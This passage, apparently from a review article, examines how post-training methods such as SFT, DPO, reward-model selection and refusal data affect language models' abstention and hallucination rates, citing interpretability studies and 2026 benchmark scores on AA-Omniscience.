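| Llama 3.3 70B | 66 | 78 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | 46 | 81 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 71 | 75 |
| s1.1 32B | 43 | 80 |

The paper reports an average drop of 24%, the average of drops of 20 and 28 percentage points. As a share of the original recall, the drops were 30% and 39%. The reasoning models often invented the missing information. They expressed more doubt in their written reasoning than in their final answers, so at least some of the time they produced the right warning and then left it out of the answer.

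Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewards for definite answers caused the drop in abstention. The developers of these two models trained them with SFT on reasoning written by stronger models, not directly on such a reward, so any effect of a reward must have come through that reasoning. The drop is therefore another case in which the choice of SFT targets determined how often a model abstained.

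Reasoning models do not always have low recall. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had a recall of 66% and an accuracy of 80%. Its recall on unanswerable science questions was 63% at low reasoning effort, 78% at medium and 60% at high. Letting s1.1 reason at greater length raised its accuracy, but its recall fell on one set of word problems and did not improve on another.

A system prompt (standing instructions given before the user's question) describing when to abstain raised recall for both ordinary and reasoning models without significantly reducing precision. Differences between released models may therefore reflect their instructions as well as their training.

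### The Llama 3 recipe

Meta's chat models and Tülu 3 started from the same pretrained Llama 3.1 models. At 8B, Meta's model had a recall of 66% and the final Tülu 3 model had 51%. At 70B, Meta's had 64% and Tülu 3 had 66%. The difference in recall between two recipes that both include SFT and DPO can therefore depend on model size.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Grattafiori, Dubey and colleagues, 2024) describes Meta's recipe, which used SFT, DPO and a reward model in each of six rounds. Meta typically sampled 10 to 30 replies to each prompt and used the reward model to choose the best. It then ran SFT on the chosen replies and other data, followed by DPO on recent human preferences. Reranking therefore helped produce the training data, but the finished model generates a single reply to each prompt. Like Cheng and colleagues, Meta added an SFT term to the DPO loss, with a weight of 0.2,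 partly to stop preferred replies from losing probability, the problem Razin and colleagues analysed.

The recipe also trained the model to decline questions it could not answer:

1. Take a passage from the pretraining data and have Llama 3 write a factual question about it.
2. Sample several answers from Llama 3.
3. Have Llama 3 grade each answer for correctness against the passage, and for how informative it is.
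4. If the answers are consistently informative but wrong, have Llama 3 write a refusal to use as a training target.

This resembles the lenient rule in *TruthRL* more than Cheng and colleagues' strict one. A question that the model answers correctly three times in ten isn't consistently wrong, so it would not get a refusal as its target. The SFT experiments on small models suggest that such a rule preserves correct answers but also many wrong guesses.

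Meta's report doesn't show whether that happened. It covers the finished models' performance on general knowledge, mathematics, code and other tasks, and the rates at which they complied with harmful requests and declined harmless ones. It does not compare factual accuracy, abstention or hallucination with and without the refusal data, or separate the effects of SFT, reward-model selection and DPO on them.

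### Knowledge and truthfulness inside the model

If post-training mainly changes when a model answers, its stored knowledge should look much the same before and after. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li et al., 2025) tested this by comparing the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B with Meta's chat version and with Tülu 3 after SFT, and repeated the main experiments on Mistral 7B.

To find where a model stores a fact, the researchers used pairs of statements such as "The city of Seattle is in France" and "The city of Paris is in France". They recorded the model's internal vectors while it read the true statement, then copied them in one at a time while it read the false one. If copying a vector pushed the model's verdict from "FALSE" towards "TRUE", that position carried knowledge relevant to the fact. The maps of these positions were almost identical before and after post-training, with correlations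 above 0.97 on all seven sets of Llama statements. Vectors from the pretrained model also shifted the verdicts of the post-trained models, but copying in the other direction often failed. Post-training had apparently kept the old representations and added new ones.

The researchers then subtracted the average vector for false statements from the average for true ones to get a "truthfulness direction". A classifier based on the pretrained model's direction separated true from false statements using the chat model's vectors with 81% to 99% accuracy, depending on the subject. Its accuracy was within 4 percentage points of that of a classifier built from the chat model itself.

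Safety refusal changed much more. Adding the chat model's own refusal direction to its internal vectors made it refuse all of 100 harmless requests, and the SFT model's direction made it refuse 98%. The pretrained model's direction produced only 8%. (It worked better on the SFT model, which refused 85% of the harmless requests.)

It is still unclear why post-trained models tend to be more overconfident than pretrained ones. One possible cause was a change in "entropy neurons", which spread or sharpen a model's probabilities without changing their order. Du and colleagues found largely the same entropy neurons, with similar properties, before and after post-training, so these neurons can't account for the difference.

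The results fit Chen and colleagues' finding that a model trained to abstain on most PopQA questions was right as often as before when made to guess. They also suggest that a reward model built from the same pretrained model starts with some ability to tell true statements from false ones. But the statements were simple, and the models judged them instead of recalling facts on their own. The study did not examine how either method affected abstention, and it left out the Tülu 3 checkpoint saved after DPO.

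### Scores of the leading models in 2026

The most useful independent figures for current models come from AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics by Jackson and colleagues at the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Its main score is the weighted score at λ = 1. At its launch in November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above 0 (Artificial Analysis, 2025). In a later Artificial Analysis ranking on the same version of the benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came first with 44 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 came second with 43.

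In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. On the new version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79% correct and a score of 67. It therefore got about 12% of questions wrong, and abstained or gave a partial answer on the remaining 9%. Fable 5.2 has the three highest scores, at different reasoning settings, and no other tested model scored above the lowest of these, 64. Memorised answers to the published questions don't seem to explain the scores, since 86 models scored on average 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones.

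The shares below are calculated from the reported accuracy, scores and hallucination rates. The first two rows use the older questions, so they are not comparable with the third.

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (version 1) | 65.4 | 22.0 | 12.6 | 43.4 | −0.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (version 1) | 67.2 | 23.8 | 9.0 | 43.4 | −4.2 |
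| Claude Fable 5.2 (version 1.1) | 79 | 12 | 9 | 67 | 43 |

Correct and wrong answers both rose by 1.8 points from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis (2026) notes that the two effects cancel out, which is true at λ = 1, where both count equally. If wrong answers count for more, the older model scores higher. Anthropic reports the same pattern for Mythos 5.1, the version of the model with looser safeguards. It abstained less than Mythos 5 on factual questions without access to documents, gave more correct and more incorrect answers, and had a slightly lower net score.

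Artificial Analysis gives Gemini 4 Carbon, at its medium setting, a hallucination rate of 4%, the lowest of any model. This rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, and Fable 5.2's is about 57%. The gap is smaller as a share of all questions, with Fable 5.2 wrong on about 12% and Gemini on less than 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest hallucination rate, at 8%, so a low rate does not require much knowledge.

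Gemini 4 Carbon's accuracy at that setting can be at most about 66%, because a higher figure would have placed it among the top three. Fable 5.2 is the better choice at λ = 1. At λ = 9, Fable 5.2 scores about −29, which is worse than always abstaining, while Gemini 4 Carbon scores above zero if it answers more than about 27% of questions correctly.

OpenAI's largest reported improvement was also a reduction in wrong answers. On the older questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a drop in hallucination rate from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra at its maximum setting, with no loss of accuracy. For a model that gets 60% of questions right, this drop would cut wrong answers from 37% of all questions to 20%.

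OpenAI's own figures are far lower than the 51% and 92%, but they come from a different test and can't be compared with them. According to Fortune (2026), the launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, against 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Later the same day the figures were 2% and 9.4%, and OpenAI kept changing them. The company said its fixes were meant to give the best estimate of available performance. The changes also affected the relative improvement, since Sol's rate was about three times Astra's in the first version and nearly five times in the second.

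Safety measures affect some of these scores too. When a question triggers a safety filter, Anthropic's Fable models can pass it to another model. This happened in about 8% of tasks across all the benchmarks Artificial Analysis (2026) ran on Fable 5, mostly on scientific questions, including some from AA-Omniscience. The older Claude Opus 4.8 answered the redirected questions, so Fable 5's results partly measure Opus 4.8.

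### Why the scores can't be credited to one method

Developers publish little about how they trained these models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement credits, in general terms, years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful difference between the training summary for Anthropic's newest models and those for earlier ones. Neither account gives the detail needed to link a change in hallucination to a change in training.

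Several changes could have produced Astra's drop in wrong answers. In Wei and colleagues' experiments on a 7B model, either "I don't know" targets in SFT or a middle reward for abstention was enough to remove most wrong answers. Better preference pairs, a new system prompt or more reasoning before each answer might also reduce them. A hidden reranker might too, and an outside tester couldn't rule it out, because they see only the final reply and not any the system sampled and discarded. Pretraining could also have contributed, because a model that has learned more facts needs to guess on fewer questions.

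Comparing models from different companies doesn't isolate the effect of a training method. Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon differ in their pretraining data, size, post-training and instructions, and there is only one finished model for each combination. Statistical adjustment can't separate that many causes with so few models. A developer could separate them by releasing copies saved after each stage, as the Allen Institute did. Better still, it could repeat one stage with a different method and the same data, then publish the shares of correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers for both versions.
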